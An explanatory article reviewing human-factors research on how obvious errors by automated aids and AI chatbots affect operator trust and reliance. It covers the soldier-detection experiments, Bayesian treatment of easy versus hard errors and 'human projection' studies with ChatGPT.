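# How obvious errors by automated aids damage trust, and whether trust falls at once or over time

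## What trust in an automated aid means, and what is disputed about its loss

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Researchers study when people use an automated system, when they ignore it, and how its mistakes affect those choices. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a task that illustrates the problem. A participant sees a photograph of open country for about three quarters of a second and has to decide whether there is a soldier in it. A computer program checks the same photograph and reports "present" or "absent". The soldier is hard to find in some photographs and easy to see in others. If the participant spots the soldier at once and the program then reports "absent", the program's error is obvious.

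The program has made an obvious error, meaning one that the operator notices easily, typically because the operator found the same case easy. The participant does not know why it happened. The program detects contrasts that suggest a human being, and the photographs it gets wrong are not necessarily the ones a person finds hard. Over a couple of hundred photographs, it might still make half as many mistakes as the participant. If so, someone who stops using it because of this one miss will do worse than someone who keeps using it. Most researchers accept that errors reduce trust, but they have been much less sure whether trust falls all at once or gradually over the following trials.

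### Trust and reliance

An automated aid is a system that advises a person, detects things for them or controls equipment on their behalf. That person, called the operator, decides whether to accept or override the aid's output. Examples of automated aids include the soldier detector, a car's navigation system and a controller that runs a factory pump.

Researchers have variously defined trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. *Measuring trust*, a comparison of trust questionnaires, links this variety to the large number of rival measures. *Trust in automation*, a much-used 2004 review by Lee and See, puts the four in order. What a person has seen and heard about an aid shapes their beliefs about it, those beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the aid or not, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust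 is the attitude that the aid will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour, such as accepting the aid's advice or leaving it in control.

The distinction between trust and reliance matters because people's reliance on an aid does not always match their trust in it. Suppose a navigation system has already sent a driver down two dead ends in a strange city. She would say she trusts it little, but she still follows it at the next junction because she does not know the way and a poor guide is better than none. In her home town, with the same low opinion of the system, she would switch it off. Lee and See report that in a similar experiment by Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz in 1997, errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar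 one.

The driver's self-confidence, her belief in her own ability to do the task without the aid, differs between the two cities. According to Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), operators decide whether to use an aid by comparing how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think they are. Suppose an operator believes she gets 80 percent of the photographs right. If an error lowers her estimate of the aid from 99 percent to 85, she has lost a good deal of trust but should go on using it. If a later error lowers the estimate from 85 to 75, she loses less trust but now has a reason to stop. A change in her behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how much her trust has changed. An operator may also trust a controller but still work by hand because there is no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

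In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the usual terms for reliance that goes wrong. Disuse is failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would give better results, and misuse is relying on an aid when ignoring it would give better results. Lee and See give real examples of both. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the controllers' potential benefit. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Both definitions depend on results, so an operator who drops an aid that is worse than her own judgement has not committed disuse, even if she acted out of anger.

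A related term, calibration, means how closely an operator's trust matches what the aid can do. It describes her attitude rather than her behaviour. Someone who thinks the soldier detector is right half the time, when it is right nine times in ten, trusts it too little, while someone who thinks it never fails trusts it too much. Losing some trust after an error is therefore often the correct response, since an operator who expected perfection has learned that she was wrong. The loss does harm when trust ends up well below what the aid's performance justifies, and it does practical harm when the operator also comes to prefer her own, worse judgement.

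### How researchers measure trust

Researchers cannot measure an attitude such as trust directly. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort the methods for measuring trust into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals. Most studies use self-report. Physiological measures, such as heart rate and recordings of brain activity, are still the least common.

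Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire at the end of a session. A widely known one comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). The researchers thought earlier questionnaires relied too heavily on their designers' theories, so they began with the words people associate with trust and distrust. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English wrote down what trust and distrust meant to them and sorted a list of 138 candidate words, which led to a working set of 96. Another 120 people then rated how closely each word related to trust or to distrust. A further group judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers derived 12 factors from the clusters in those judgements and wrote the questionnaire around them.

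For trust in machines, the average ratings of the words for trust and for distrust correlated at about −.95, making the two near-perfect opposites. This gives studies of lost trust some support for treating a fall in trust and a rise in distrust as the same change. The support is limited, because these participants only rated words and never worked with a machine that failed them.

A questionnaire of a dozen items is too long to repeat after every decision, and one completed at the end depends on memory. The review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists recall bias among the weaknesses of such questionnaires, and also notes that the answers imperfectly match what people do.

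The alternative is to ask one short question many times. For example, the participant might rate her trust in the detector after each photograph. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, took similar repeated measurements during a single simulated drive in an automated car, which malfunctioned for only some participants. *Trust in automated vehicles* also covers handset controls with which people report their trust continuously. Repeated ratings show how trust changes during the session, whereas a final questionnaire gives only one value. However, they interrupt the participant. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes self-report as too intrusive for applied settings, and asking someone about trust twenty times may also make her think about it more than she otherwise would.

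Instead of asking questions, researchers can record choices, such as whether the operator accepts or overrides the aid's advice, or whether she picks manual or automatic control. In the soldier task, Dzindolet and colleagues measured disuse by counting how often participants got a photograph wrong when the aid had got it right, and misuse by counting how often they were wrong when the aid was wrong too. Choices are usually what an employer or a designer cares about, but the driver in the strange city shows that they are an imperfect guide to trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that a person who thinks highly of an aid and one who does not can both decide to rely on it, and their behaviour alone cannot separate them.

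How an operator's trust appears to change over time may depend on whether the experimenter gives a questionnaire at the end, asks about trust after every trial, or counts how often the operator overrides the aid. Some of these methods may not show how trust changes over time at all.

### How far, how fast and for how long

Researchers have described the timing of the loss of trust in two ways. Dzindolet and colleagues report that Muir, one of the first to study trust in automation, predicted that trust would fall rapidly after a failure and then recover slowly while the system worked without errors. Lee and See write that faults cause trust to decline over time.

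"Rapidly" and "over time" describe only how fast trust falls. It helps to consider separately how far trust falls and how long it stays low.

The size of the loss is the difference between trust before the error and the lowest level it reaches afterwards. Many things besides the error could affect it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes two fictional patients, Mark and Brian, who both have a symptom that might point to colon cancer. A clinical decision system rates both as very low risk and finds a colonoscopy unnecessary. Mark, who is well insured and anxious about his health, insists on one anyway, and his doctors find and remove cancerous polyps. Brian cannot afford one and is soon diagnosed with cancer. The system made the same mistake in both cases, but it is far from clear that the two men should, or would, lose the same amount of trust in it. Knowing how much trust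 each man lost would still not tell us how quickly he lost it.

The speed of trust loss needs a definition that an experiment can check. A drop is abrupt if most of the eventual loss, which can reasonably mean more than half, has happened by the first measurement after the error. A decline is gradual if the loss is spread over several interactions after the error. The ratings below are invented trust scores, out of 100, for three operators whose aids each make one obvious error.

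| Operator | Before the error | 1st trial after | 2nd trial | 3rd trial | 10th trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 43 | 41 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 63 | 57 | 42 |
| C | 80 | 72 | 76 | 79 | 80 |

Operators A and B lose almost the same amount of trust by the tenth trial. A's drop is abrupt, with three quarters of the loss occurring by the first rating, while B's is gradual, with only about a quarter occurring by then. C's drop is also abrupt, since her rating is never lower than on the first trial, but it is small and her trust soon recovers. A study that reported only "trust fell immediately" would group A with C, though A may well give up on her aid and C almost certainly will not.

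The figures for A and B also show why the two camps can disagree less than they seem to. In both rows, the operator's trust moves a fixed share of the remaining distance to 40 on every trial, three quarters for A and one quarter for B. Lee and See describe this general pattern. They write that the effect of a fault is "not instantaneous", but also, in the same passage, that the largest effect comes immediately, with a residue over time, so either camp could quote them. Whether the loss looks sudden or gradual depends on the size of the share, which they express through a time constant, a measure of how quickly trust moves to a new level after the aid's performance changes.

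Repeated errors make it harder to tell an immediate loss of trust from a gradual one. If an aid fails on trials 1, 4 and 7, and the operator's trust drops slightly right after each failure, a graph of the whole session will look like a gradual decline even though each drop was immediate. Evidence for a gradual decline in the strict sense has to show that trust keeps falling on trials where the aid has given the operator no new reason to lose trust.

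How long trust stays low depends partly on whether the fault is still there. Lee and See call a fault acute if it passes and the aid then works as well as before, and chronic if it lasts. After an acute fault, trust falls and then recovers. With a chronic fault, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. Recovery also takes time and can remain incomplete. One likely reason is that an operator who has switched off a pump controller cannot see that it has improved. The soldier detector, however, keeps showing its reports on the screen whether or not anyone acts on them, so an operator who has stopped trusting it can still notice that it is usually right.

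That chance may not be enough. In *Most people don't trust automation*, a researcher recounts an experiment in which an aid's reliability rose from 50 percent to 100 percent over 300 trials, but users never regained their trust in it. The result is evidence of how long distrust can last. It shows little about how fast trust falls, and nothing about what a single obvious error does to trust in an otherwise good aid, because this aid was wrong half the time at the start.

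## The account on which an unexplained obvious error breaks trust

Mary Dzindolet, Hall Beck, Linda Pierce and their colleagues proposed an explanation of how one obvious error can make an operator lose trust in a good aid. They developed it in experiments around 2000, most of which used the soldier-detection task.

On this account, an operator starts out expecting a program that detects soldiers in photographs to be right nearly all the time. She then sees a photograph with a soldier in plain view. Because he is easy for her to spot, she assumes the program will find him too, but it reports "absent". She is certain of her own answer, and since nobody has told her how the program might go wrong, she has no way to excuse the error. She concludes that the program is unreliable, perhaps on other photographs as well. Her trust falls, and the next time she has to choose between the program's judgement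 and her own, she picks her own.

If one of the early steps is missing, the later ones should not follow. An operator who expected little of the program would have little trust to lose. If the photograph was hard to read, an operator would first suspect that she had made the mistake herself. If she knew that the program detects only contrasts, she might understand how it could miss a soldier she had recognised by his outline.

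### The soldier-detection task

Each participant saw about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma. About half showed one soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees, and the rest showed nobody. The program, which Dzindolet and colleagues call the "contrast detector", displayed a red circle with each "present" report and a green circle with each "absent" report.

Participants could take as long as they liked to decide. The experimenters told them that reporting a soldier who was not there was as serious as missing one who was. After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

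People who get a glimpse of three quarters of a second make enough mistakes for a decent aid to help them. The timing of the detector's report mattered a good deal. In some experiments, participants saw the report before they answered, and in others they saw it only after they had answered and rated their confidence.

### What people expect before they start

The account begins with what Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) call a bias toward automation. Before they have used an automated aid, many people expect it to perform almost perfectly. To measure this expectation, the experimenters told half of their participants that they would see the contrast detector's decisions on 200 photographs, and the other half that they would see the previous participant's decisions. Both groups learned that their aid was not perfect, then forecast how many errors it would make.

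On average, participants expected the detector to make 14.19 errors in 200, or be about 93 percent correct, and the previous participant to make 46.17, or be 77 percent correct. Guessing would get half the answers right. The experimenters decided which aid each participant heard about, and nobody had yet seen either aid at work, so the gap of 32 errors reflects what people believed about machines and about other people in general. The gap may not hold for every machine or period. Dzindolet and colleagues mention that earlier researchers, including Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry in 1973, had found that people began with negative expectations of automation.

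The forecast also makes the explanation harder to accept, because someone who expects 14 errors should not be shocked by one. Suppose the operator is as confident in her forecast of 93 percent as she would be if she had watched the detector judge 20 photographs and get 18.6 right. One more error lowers her estimate to 18.6 out of 21, or 89 percent. If her forecast carried the weight of only ten photographs, one error would lower it to 85 percent, still well above what participants expected of another person.

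An operator who only counted errors would therefore keep using the detector. If one error breaks her trust, she must be treating it as worse than the errors she expected. Perhaps she expected the detector to fail on the hard photographs, where she would fail too. But the forecasts cover only the number of errors, so they do not show which photographs people expected the detector to get wrong.

An error on an easy photograph may also be easier to notice. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of people's brain responses to errors by automated agents, makes this point about tasks that operators can easily do themselves. It compares the effect to the surprise pilots feel when an autopilot does something that doesn't fit their idea of how it works. One of the brain responses correlated with participants' trust ratings, which links noticing errors to trust in general, but this correlation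 does not compare errors on easy tasks with errors on hard ones.

### Choosing the worse record

The main evidence of disuse comes from the experiments in which participants saw the detector's report last. After all 200 photographs, the experimenters told some participants how many errors they and the detector had made. They then offered each participant 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Each participant chose whether her own decisions or the detector's would count and explained the choice in writing.

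Among participants who had learned that the detector had far outperformed them, 81 percent still chose their own decisions over the detector's. In a similar 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67 percent of students did the same, even though they knew that their aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. These choices were disuse in the strict sense.

The mistake cost little, though. A participant who had made 40 errors, with a detector that had made 20, could expect eight correct decisions out of ten from herself and nine from the detector. The difference was worth only 50 cents, so she might choose to rely on her own decisions even if she knew the detector was more accurate.

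It is unclear how larger stakes would affect people's use of an aid. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people with a lot to lose put more effort into a task and leave less of it to the aid, and they mention Gulf War soldiers who said in interviews that they had turned their automated systems off. Yet they also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in their own experiments. They had not tested either prediction, but the two may be compatible, since effort matters during a task and the coupon choice was a bet on past performance.

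Participants also made the coupon choice only once, after the last photograph, so it could not show whether they lost trust in the detector right after its first obvious error or gradually during the session.

Comparisons with human aids give the explanation better support. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, ran three experiments with nearly 275 students. Participants generally tended to rely on themselves. They said they favoured automated aids over human aids, but were more likely to disuse the automated ones. A general preference for one's own judgement would reduce reliance on both kinds of aid, so it does not explain why participants were more likely to disuse the kind they said they favoured.

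High expectations could explain the loss of trust, because people who expect a machine to be nearly perfect have more trust to lose when it makes an obvious error. Dzindolet and colleagues accounted for the discrepancy between the two results by assuming a perfect automation schema, the belief that automation either works perfectly or is useless. The results do not show that participants held this belief.

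### When the aid answers first

Participants behaved differently when they saw the detector's report before they answered. In one such experiment, the detector was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew its accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues calculated the error rate as one minus the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms, so a perfect observer scores 0 and a guesser scores .50. This measure comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a readiness to say "yes".

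Participants had an error rate of .27 on photographs that the detector got wrong and .13 on photographs that it got right. The researchers concluded that participants were more prone to misuse than to disuse, whatever the detector's accuracy.

If both sets of photographs were equally hard, a participant who ignored the detector would have had about the same error rate on each. The gap between the two observed rates suggests that participants shifted their answers toward the detector's reports, which added errors when the detector was wrong and prevented them when it was right. Whether participants relied on it too much depends on how its accuracy compared with theirs.

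Dzindolet and colleagues attribute this pull to automation bias, a term that Mosier and Skitka introduced in 1996 for using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of making the effort to look and think carefully. It differs from the confusingly similar term "bias toward automation", which refers to an expectation about how good machines are. Dzindolet and colleagues would expect people to use another person's answer as a shortcut in the same way.

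The order also affects whether the operator notices an error. Suppose she glimpses a soldier and then reads "absent" before she has made up her mind. She may decide that she imagined him, in which case she never learns that the detector was wrong and has no reason to trust it less. If she has already answered "present" with high confidence, she sees the detector contradict her, and the same mistake becomes obvious.

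A more recent experiment also suggests that people follow an aid's wrong answers. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants judged pairs of faces with the help of a simulated facial recognition system. The researchers compared two trials that showed the system's wrong answer with two that showed no answer. The 130 participants who trusted the system averaged 1.55 correct out of two when they saw no answer and 1.06 when they saw the wrong one. The 30 who did not trust it averaged 1.57 and 1.33. Even people who distrusted the system seem to have followed some of its wrong answers, although two trials per condition is limited evidence.

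Dzindolet and colleagues call the comparison between the two procedures in the soldier task indirect evidence. The experiments differed in more than the order of events. When the detector reported first, they measured participants' answers to individual photographs, but when it reported last, they measured a single bet at the end. If the detector had done better than the participant, choosing it was never a mistake, so the bet could reveal only disuse. The order in which people see the aid's answer probably matters, but we cannot tell from these experiments how much of the difference it explains.

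### Hiding the aid's individual decisions

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies that examined trust more directly, again using students and the Fort Sill photographs. Participants at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

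*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, a later review, describes how this affected reliance. People with no experience of the aid tended to trust it, which led to misuse when it was worse than their own judgement. People who had worked with it tended toward disuse, even when it was better than they were. This fits the explanation, but working with an aid also gives people practice at the task, which could raise their confidence in themselves.

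The second of the three studies came closer to separating these possibilities. Some participants received continuous feedback showing that the aid was doing better than they were, but could not see its individual decisions. They knew from the feedback that the aid made errors, but they never saw it miss a soldier they had spotted themselves. In this group, disuse disappeared and participants relied on the aid appropriately.

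The strongest evidence for this explanation from these experiments is that people who had less information about the aid made better use of it. Participants who saw every decision as well as the running comparison knew everything the others knew and more, so if they had used the extra information well, they would have relied on the aid at least as sensibly. Watching the individual decisions apparently led them to give too little weight to the overall record.

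The review concludes instead that feedback about the aid's performance teaches people when to rely on it. In another experiment, from 2000, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found less disuse when participants received feedback on the detector's superior performance after each trial, at the end of the session, or both. But feedback alone does not guarantee good choices, since the 81 percent who bet on themselves had also learned that the detector was better, though only at the end, after 200 chances to see it disagree with them.

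The result still does not show that obvious errors did the damage. Hiding the aid's decisions hides every disagreement, including those in which the aid was right. If a participant overlooks a well-camouflaged soldier and the detector reports "present", she may count that as an error by the detector. A person who sees 200 decisions could therefore think badly of the aid partly because of her own mistakes. To separate the effect of those mistakes from the effect of the aid's obvious errors, an experimenter has to control which photographs the aid gets wrong, as Madhavan and colleagues did in later work.

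The table shows how far the experiments tested each step directly.

| Step | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| High initial expectation | Measured it with forecasts, and varied whether the aid was a machine or a person |
| Confident judgement of an easy case | Used photographs of varying difficulty and recorded confidence |
| Assumption that the aid will agree | Inferred it |
| Visible disagreement | Varied whether participants could see the aid's decisions |
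| No available reason for the error | Varied whether participants received an explanation |
| Loss of trust | Measured it with participants' own reports |
| Choice to rely on oneself | Measured it with the coupon choice, and inferred that lost trust was one of its causes |

The assumption that the aid will agree is central to the explanation because it makes an easy photograph a test of the aid, but it is the step with the least direct evidence. The last step is also open to question, because people may choose their own decisions over a better aid's for reasons other than lost trust.

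### Other reasons for relying on oneself

Operators weigh an aid's reliability against their own, so trust in the aid does not determine reliance by itself. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) call the result of that comparison the aid's perceived utility. They cite experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant by hand or automatically. People's use of the automation depended on how good they thought it was relative to themselves. But participants rarely changed their choice within a session, even after a failure, which does not fit well with the idea that errors quickly drive people to manual control.

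An operator who compares her own accuracy with an aid's can misjudge either one. Suppose she is right 80 percent of the time but believes she is right 90 percent of the time. Her detector is right 90 percent of the time, and one of its errors has lowered her estimate of its accuracy from 93 percent to 89. She now prefers her own judgement, which is disuse, even though her estimate of the detector is only one point too low. The detector's error prompted the change, but her larger mistake is overestimating her own accuracy by ten points.

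Dzindolet and colleagues expect this to be common because social psychology research has found that people overestimate their abilities in many other settings, though they offer it as a hypothesis for the soldier task. It would also help explain why feedback works, since a participant who learns her own score and the aid's can correct her view of both.

In one experiment, 23 percent of participants justified their disuse in their written explanations of the coupon choice by saying that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. That is a modest share if low trust is supposed to be the main cause of disuse. Trust may still have influenced the others, since people do not always know or report why they chose something, but the modest share is a reason to look at what else participants wrote.

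Among participants who had learned that the detector made about as many errors as they did, 71 percent justified relying on themselves by saying that they would not earn more by relying on the detector. This was true, so their choice was not disuse, but it gave them no reason to prefer themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on oneself gives people an illusion of control, and they cite Langer's finding that people often behave illogically to have one. The researchers inferred this motive from participants' choices and did not vary how much control participants felt they had.

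Others felt a duty to rely on themselves. One student wrote that it seemed more "fair" for the reward to depend on their own performance. Twenty-four participants with a human aid (44 percent) gave such reasons, but only nine with an automated aid (17 percent) did. A sense of duty therefore cannot explain why people disuse automated aids more than human ones. If anything, it should have led them to disuse human aids more.

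Some self-reliance clearly has nothing to do with machines. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what participants believed was another person. The researchers found high disuse of both.

People may also know the aid is better and still decide against it. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish this from an appraisal error, in which the operator misjudges which option is better. The explanation based on obvious errors describes an appraisal error, since the operator ends up with too low an opinion of the aid.

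Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, tested the alternative by varying how much people had invested in the result. Some participants could rely on either their own performance or an automated device, while others could rely on either another person's performance or the device. Participants were told how many errors each had made, so that nobody had to guess. Those who could rely on their own performance showed more disuse of the device, and less misuse, than those who could rely on another person's.

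Beck and colleagues call this a John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. Personal investment can therefore cause disuse even when people know the scores. Rivalry with a machine could also explain why automated aids fare worse than human ones, which a sense of duty could not.

However, rivalry does not easily explain the 2003 result. Participants who received continuous feedback were told repeatedly that the aid was outperforming them, which should have made any rivalry stronger. They still relied on the aid when they could not see its individual decisions.

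## Whether errors on easy tasks cost more trust, and whether they should

In two experiments, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) chose which cases an automated aid would get wrong, so they could compare an aid that failed on easy cases with one that failed only on difficult cases. The soldier-detection studies lacked this control.

Participants had to detect targets with the aid's help, and they found some trials easy and others difficult. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. Participants whose aid missed easy targets distrusted it more. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, even though it missed no targets there and those were the trials where they most needed help.

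The second experiment also varied the type of error. For some participants the aid missed targets, and for others it gave false alarms, reporting targets that were not there. The aid erred either only on difficult trials or on both difficult and easy ones. This is closer to real life, since few machines fail only on easy cases. Errors on easy trials again led participants to distrust the aid and to disagree with it more on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

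Participants who saw easy errors also performed worse overall. Madhavan and colleagues traced this to a lower decision criterion, meaning that participants wanted less evidence before saying a target was present. Lowering the criterion makes sense when an aid misses targets, because the operator has to catch them, but it makes less sense when the aid reports targets that aren't there. Since both types of error had similar effects, participants seem to have lost confidence in the aid as a whole instead of correcting for its particular fault.

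Errors on easy tasks could damage trust more because people notice more of them. Suppose two aids each miss ten targets, one on easy trials and the other on difficult trials. An operator working without feedback might notice nine of the easy misses but only three of the difficult ones, because she overlooked the other seven targets herself. She would then have three times as many reasons to distrust the first aid, even if she treated every error alike. But an operator who notices both kinds of error may still treat the easy one as stronger evidence that an aid is unreliable, and she may be right to do so.

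### Why one easy error can justify a large loss of trust

An operator who only counts errors ignores that some errors are more informative than others. For example, misspelling "cat" is stronger evidence of poor spelling than misspelling "liaison", because good spellers often misspell "liaison" but almost never misspell "cat".

The same reasoning works for aids. Suppose an aid is either good or poor, and an operator starts out 90 percent sure that hers is good. A good aid errs on 1 percent of easy cases and 20 percent of hard ones, while a poor aid errs on 20 percent of easy cases and 40 percent of hard ones. These numbers are invented, but the method is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence.

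If 1,000 such aids, 900 good and 100 poor, each judge one easy case, nine of the good aids and 20 of the poor ones get it wrong. Only nine of the 29 aids that failed are good, so an operator who sees her aid fail an easy case should be about 31 percent sure that it is good. If each aid judges a hard case instead, 180 good aids and 40 poor ones get it wrong, so an operator who sees her aid fail should still be about 82 percent sure that it is good.

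This also affects what she should do on hard cases. Before any error, she should expect the aid to get 78 percent of hard cases right. After an error on a hard case she should expect 76 percent, and after an error on an easy case 66 percent. If she gets 70 percent of hard cases right by herself, she should keep using the aid for them after it errs on a hard case, but stop after it errs on an easy one. So participants who disagree with an aid on hard trials because it failed on easy ones could be reasoning well.

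The example also weakens the case for the perfect automation schema. The operator lost about two thirds of her confidence after one error only because she believed that good aids rarely fail on easy cases. She never expected perfection or concluded that the aid was useless. How much confidence she loses depends heavily on how sure she was at the start. If she had been 99 percent sure that her aid was good, perhaps after a long time working with it, the same error would have left her 83 percent sure.

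Correct answers should restore her confidence, but slowly. With the same numbers, and assuming each case is independent, she would need to see 15 correct answers on easy cases to be 90 percent sure again. Correct answers on hard cases are a little more informative because poor aids get fewer of them right, so 11 would be enough.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, give a general version of this argument. They assume that an observer sees each person or machine as having a single level of ability and each task as having a single level of difficulty, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. For a failure on an easy task to be more damaging than one on a hard task, a weak performer's failure rate must exceed a strong performer's by a larger factor on easy tasks than on hard ones. In the example, the factor is 20 on easy cases and 2 on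 hard cases. The statistical models used to score standardised tests work in this way, so the inference is reasonable when made about pupils.

### When what is easy for people is not easy for the machine

The inference about pupils works because most pupils find the same questions hard, but the tasks that are hard for an automated aid may differ from those that are hard for people. If the contrast detector misses a soldier in plain view because his uniform matches the ground behind him, that does not make it any worse at finding the soldiers that people overlook.

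Suppose an aid is equally likely to err on cases that people find easy and cases they find hard. A good aid errs on 10 percent of cases and a poor one on 30 percent. If 900 of 1,000 aids are good and 100 are poor, 90 good aids and 30 poor ones will err on any given case. After one error, the operator should therefore be 75 percent sure that her aid is good, whether she found the case easy or hard.

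| Assumption about the aid | Case it gets wrong | Good aid's error rate | Poor aid's error rate | Probability that the aid is good after one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It finds the same cases easy as people do | Easy | 1% | 20% | 0.31 |
| It finds the same cases easy as people do | Hard | 20% | 40% | 0.82 |
| Human difficulty makes no difference to it | Easy or hard | 10% | 30% | 0.75 |

She should still lose some trust, because any error is evidence against the aid, but she should only lower the share of hard cases she expects it to get right from 88 percent to 85 percent. If she wrongly assumed that the aid finds the same cases easy as she does, she would expect only 66 percent. Because she is right 70 percent of the time herself, she would then stop using an aid that is much better than she is. She would reason the same way in both situations, and would abandon the aid because of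 a false belief about it.

Whether people overreact to easy errors therefore depends on the aid. An aid that imitates human judgement may well fail where people fail, in which case an error on an easy task suggests that it will also do badly on difficult ones. In the first experiment by Madhavan and colleagues, the aid's misses on easy trials were a poor guide to its performance on difficult ones, so this inference misled participants. They would have had trouble discovering this themselves. A person can't learn that an aid is good at difficult cases without knowing the right answers, and those are the cases where she is least sure.

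Most real aids probably fall between the two assumptions. In Dreyfuss and Raux's formula, the difficulty that people attribute to a task for a machine is λ times its difficulty for people, plus (1 − λ) times its actual difficulty for the machine, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, people judge the machine entirely by what they find hard themselves, and at λ = 0 they judge the task's difficulty for the machine correctly. Dreyfuss and Raux call the tendency to judge a machine by human difficulty "human projection".

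They treat it as understandable. A person who has only a vague idea of which tasks are hard for a machine has to start from something, and the obvious starting point is which tasks are hard for people. In their model, λ reflects how much she relies on that starting point when her information about the machine is unclear.

### Do people judge AI systems this way?

Dreyfuss and Raux tested their idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science. They measured each problem's difficulty for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version), which answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average person. ChatGPT failed roughly one problem in five whether people found the problems easy or hard, so on these problems it was much like the aid in the table's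 last row.

But participants expected ChatGPT to have more trouble with the problems that people find harder. On average, they thought it had about a 90 percent chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65 percent chance of solving the hardest. For another person, their estimates fell from about 85 percent to 30 percent, so they did think ChatGPT was better than people at hard problems.

In another part of the experiment, 809 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a very hard problem, then estimated it again after seeing how ChatGPT had done on a different problem. Some saw it fail an easy problem that about 9 percent of people get wrong. Others saw it fail a problem that about 77 percent get wrong. Participants lowered their estimates more after seeing ChatGPT fail the easy problem, and Dreyfuss and Raux's regression implies a difference of about five percentage points.

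Five points is little extra damage for a kind of error that is said to break trust. The experimenters told participants whether ChatGPT had been right or wrong, so participants were no more likely to notice a failure on an easy task than on a hard one. The extra damage must therefore have come from what they inferred from the failure. In the experiments by Madhavan and colleagues, easy errors may have done more harm partly because participants were more likely to spot them.

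People also make this inference about other people. When participants judged another person in the same way, the regression implies a difference of about 11 points between easy and hard failures. If anything, they were more lenient with the machine when it failed an easy task.

People also infer a lot from successes. A success on a hard problem raised estimates of ChatGPT's performance more than a success on an easy one, by about 13 points on the same kind of calculation. Projection can therefore make people trust a machine too much as well as too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed this with another set of decisions, in which 117 participants repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should attempt a problem and then saw whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66 percent of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right 78 percent of the time on easy ones and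 23 percent on hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems.

After 60 such choices, participants settled on a policy for each type of problem. When the AI had a name and a chatty, humanlike manner, 34 percent of participants chose it for every type, compared with 15 percent when the experimenters presented it as a neutral "black box". These participants misused the AI by giving it the easy problems too, apparently because they took its success on hard problems as proof that it could do easy ones. Making the AI seem less human reduced this mistake, which supports the idea that participants were judging it by a human standard.

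### Useless answers that a person would not give

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey sometimes answers a different question from the one asked. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat and an answer about the best brand of baby food would both be unhelpful, but a person might misunderstand the question in the first way and would hardly ever do so in the second.

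The researchers collected pairs of real answers that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They showed one group of current or expecting parents the more reasonable answers and another group the less reasonable ones, with about 450 people in each. Both groups lost trust in Dewey, but the loss was 75 percent larger among those who saw the less reasonable answers. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. Forty-nine percent of those who had seen the more reasonable answers chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen the less reasonable ones.

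This is the best evidence in the paper that the strangeness of an error matters, because the two sets of answers were equally useless. It also concerns a system that people could use after the experiment. The evidence on later use is thinner. In the group that saw reasonable mistakes, 3.3 percent later used Dewey, compared with 1.3 percent in the other group, or roughly 15 people against six. The parents also saw a selection of Dewey's failures instead of coming across errors while using it themselves. Most of its answers are useful, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much trust an ordinary user would lose.

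A larger survey supports the same conclusion about easy failures. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 judgements about language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates.

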